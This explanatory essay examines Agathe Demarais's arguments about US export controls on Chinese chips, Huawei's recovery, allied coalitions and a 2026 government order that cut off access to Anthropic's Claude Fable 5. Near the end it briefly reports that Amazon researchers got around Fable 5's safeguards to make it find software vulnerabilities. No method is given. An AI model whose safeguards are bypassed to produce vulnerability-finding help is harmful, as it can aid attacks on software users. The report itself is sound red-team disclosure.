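Demarais came to write about chips through her work on sanctions. Chapter 10 of *Backfire* covers American export controls and Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, under the subtitle "Why Decoupling from China Would Backfire". Decoupling means separating the American and Chinese economies, starting with technology. Jentleson and colleagues thought the chapter supported the claim in its subtitle, though they doubted the book's larger claim.

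Huawei is a natural subject for a sanctions specialist. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the company on a list of firms that Americans may not supply without a licence. Huawei could still buy chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. In 2020 the department extended its rules to chips made abroad for Huawei with American tools or software. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some, so TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. The extended rule works much like secondary sanctions, except that it relies on foreign companies' need for American equipment rather than for the dollar. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021.

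On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department extended its restrictions from particular companies to China as a whole. Its new rules required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the equipment to make advanced chips. They also stopped American citizens and residents from helping Chinese factories make such chips. Sheehan (2022), in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, judged that Washington meant to do fatal damage to China's chipmaking. One observer called the rules "an act of war", according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025).

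Demarais's book came out on 22 November, less than seven weeks later. Edoardo Campanella pointed out in Project Syndicate that she had finished the manuscript before the rules appeared, and called her argument "prescient". Her first article on the subject for the American magazine *Foreign Policy* was probably "How the U.S.-Chinese Technology War Is Changing the World", published that month and apparently adapted from the book.

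### The column and Europe's technology policy

It is unclear when her regular column for Foreign Policy began. The last piece listed on the magazine's author page, presumably the oldest, carries a photograph of Joe Biden holding a microchip. Judging by the other photographs, she has also written about Gazprom, Russia's central bank and oil tankers, Chinese electric cars and shipyards, a Chinese-built railway in Malaysia, and Marine Le Pen's links with Moscow. The column is mostly about Russia and China, and technology is one of several subjects it covers.

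Her technology writing for European readers is often about companies. In an article carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles, she examined de-risking, which means reducing dependence on a foreign supplier or market, usually China, without ending trade with it. She wrote that two-thirds of EU firms had no plans to shift away from China. The EU's main tools for de-risking in technology would be export controls and screening of European investment abroad, and both would reduce what European technology firms earn in China. She thought the EU's priority should be to win these firms over, but that it had few ways to do so.

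This problem is harder than the one Washington faced with Total in Iran. A European chip company that keeps selling to China doesn't risk losing a bigger market unless its own government creates that risk.

Her later work on technology also covers energy. ECFR's *Agathe Demarais on the role of EU sanctions in deterring Chinese aggression*, a list of her media appearances, includes an op-ed on how Trump's tariffs and investment policies affect clean technology.

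### How a control loses its force

In the November 2026 interview with Carnegie India, Demarais argued that export controls hurt at first because the target can't quickly replace what it has lost. But they also push the target towards self-sufficiency, by giving its government and companies a reason to pay for domestic suppliers, even inferior ones. The seller loses customers, and so has less money for research. If the target eventually makes the product itself, the seller loses its leverage. A country that acts alone also loses sales to foreign competitors, which is why she stresses coalitions.

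Huawei's experience after the book came out fits the first half of this well. In August 2023 the company launched a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. TSMC had been making chips of that class since 2018, so Huawei had recovered, but with technology about five years old.

Estimates of the seller's losses depend on what they measure. In *Decoupling Risks*, Long (2025) modelled a complete break in the chip trade between the United States and China, and estimated that American firms would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. Companies in South Korea, the EU, Taiwan and Japan would gain about $62 billion, and companies in mainland China only $9 billion. These figures support Demarais's view on coalitions much more than her view on self-sufficiency, at least over one year. Long wrote for ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology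 companies, and argues for keeping controls to a minimum.

The break in that model is hypothetical. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* takes its evidence on the effect of the actual controls from an April 2024 report by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that American suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value when controls hit their Chinese customers. Yet Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chips, increased its annual sales from $27 billion to $130 billion in the two financial years after the October 2022 rules. It would have sold more without them, but it has still had plenty of money for research. The loss of revenue is so far the weakest part of her argument, at least for AI chips.

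### When are controls worth the cost?

In Demarais's view, a narrow aim and a short duration are two of the things that help sanctions work. The chip rules on China have neither, since they cover much of an industry, have no end date and have been expanded several times.

US technology export controls have won more support from allies than some readers of her book expected. The Diplomat's *Europe's Misgivings About Sanctions Don't Bode Well for US Export Controls* (2023) used her account of European resentment to question whether the controls could work. The controls needed help from the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. The Dutch government announced its own new limits the following month, and Japan also joined.

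Such a coalition is hard to keep together. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) looks for lessons in CoCom, the committee through which Western governments restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. Its controls tended to expand and leak, and they strained relations between allies. In the 1980s, for example, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba sold the Soviet Union machine tools that helped it build quieter submarines. The allies traded far less with the Soviet Union than they now do with China, so they gave up less by restricting sales.

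Demarais doesn't seem to have said how much damage a control must do to its target to justify its cost. Her work on Russia suggests that slowing an opponent can be enough. ECFR's *Media mentions* notes her analysis of both the impact and the limits of Western export controls on Russian technology. Russia has a much weaker chip industry than China, a broad coalition applies the controls, and they are useful even if they hold Russia back only while the war lasts. Controls on China have to work for longer, against a country better able to replace what it loses.

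### Would China have done it anyway?

Critics say she has cause and effect backwards. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* argues that China set out to stop relying on foreign chipmaking equipment long before Washington expanded its controls. Beijing created a national chip fund in 2014 and set targets for domestic technology in its "Made in China 2025" plan a year later. If China was going to replace American suppliers anyway, Washington gave up little by cutting China off early.

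Beijing wanted self-sufficiency before the American controls, but the controls changed what Chinese companies did. Chinese chipmakers had long preferred foreign equipment because it was better. ECFR's *The power of control*, by colleagues of Demarais, says that after October 2022 Beijing pressed its companies to eliminate foreign suppliers. By then those companies also had reason to fear the next American rule. Demarais's claim that controls "fuel" the push for self-sufficiency therefore holds up, as long as it doesn't mean that the controls started it.

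Something close to a test came in January 2026, when the Trump administration lifted the ban on selling China Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip one generation behind the company's best. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, called the decision a significant change from the policy since 2022 of keeping "as large of a lead as possible". But Tech Policy Press' *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* reports that Beijing planned to let its companies buy the chip only in exceptional circumstances. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified that no sale had been finalized and that China's policy was an obstacle, according to a May opinion piece in The Washington Times, *Air Force One diplomacy could reopen China to American chips*.

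This suggests that Beijing wants its own chips even when American ones are on sale, as the critics say, and that a seller can't easily win back a market it has closed, as Demarais argues. Either way, it weakens the case for loosening controls to keep China dependent.

The critics also claim that controls still slow China down, even if they make it more determined. Much of this debate began in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI by forcing engineers to use computing power more efficiently. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) answered that DeepSeek had trained its V3 model on Nvidia chips because Huawei's were worse and harder to get. Huawei's 2022 AI chip was only 1.2 times as good as its predecessor,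 while the industry's leaders were tripling performance with each generation.

RAND expected Huawei to fall further behind, but by July 2026 that was less certain. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*, found that controls had slowed China's chip industry but that older equipment was helping it narrow the gap in AI hardware. China can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, which cost $250 million each, so its factories use older ones and expose the same layer of a chip several times to get finer patterns. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Chip War With China Is Failing* describes SMIC pushing foreign equipment beyond its rated limits.

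This method is expensive. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* cites estimates that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent and yields about a third as many usable chips. A government can subsidise the extra cost for strategic reasons.

The effect on AI models is smaller. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, cites a Stanford report in which the best closed model led the best open one by only 3.3% on a leaderboard where users compare answers. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the gap is a rough guide to China's position. It probably understates the American lead on difficult work, and it doesn't show how many users each country has the chips to serve. Still, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reasonably concludes that hardware controls alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI,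 though the critics' case is stronger on chips.

The best evidence for Demarais's view may be China's retaliation against American controls, in which it restricted exports of rare earths and other critical minerals. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, argues that this frightened the Trump administration into a truce over technology, including looser rules on AI chips. The United States thus lost some of its leverage before China could make equivalent chips.

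She expects the same process to work against Beijing. On the Carnegie podcast, she said that buyers can adapt to controls on rare earths, and that Norway had become the EU's top supplier of rare earth compounds. But many European manufacturers need finished magnets, and China still makes about nine-tenths of the world's supply, so Europe will probably also take years to adapt.

### AI models and the "off switch"

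In the same interview, Demarais said that export controls on an American frontier AI model had shown that closed models have an "off switch", while Chinese models are open-weight. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds. The developer of a closed model keeps them on servers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run it on their own computers.

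The podcast's episode note doesn't name the American model, but she almost certainly meant Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the US government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

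The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that an administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. The government had not published the order when Just Security examined it in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), so its legal basis was hard to assess. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

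Demarais is interested here in whether foreign customers can rely on a supplier, and none of her publications listed by ECFR is about AI safety or alignment. In the interview she suggested that reliability could become as important as capability in technology. Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) drew a similar lesson, treating the order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal. Washington had hurt its allies while dealing with another issue and then reversed course, as it did in the Rusal case.

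Europe probably lost little. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* pointed out that users could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was about as capable, or to open models a few months behind. But GPT-5.5 was also a closed American model, so switching to it would not have protected users from a wider order.

Open weights do offer that protection, but the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* notes that developers can't recall released weights and that users can easily remove the safeguards. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that governments can still apply controls elsewhere in the supply chain. Chips are an obvious place, since a company that downloads a Chinese model still needs hardware to run it, and that hardware is often American.

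Saillofest (October 2026) reported in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l'exportation de ses modèles d'IA* that China was also preparing export controls on its own AI models. A European company could keep using a model it had already downloaded, but might not be able to get later ones.
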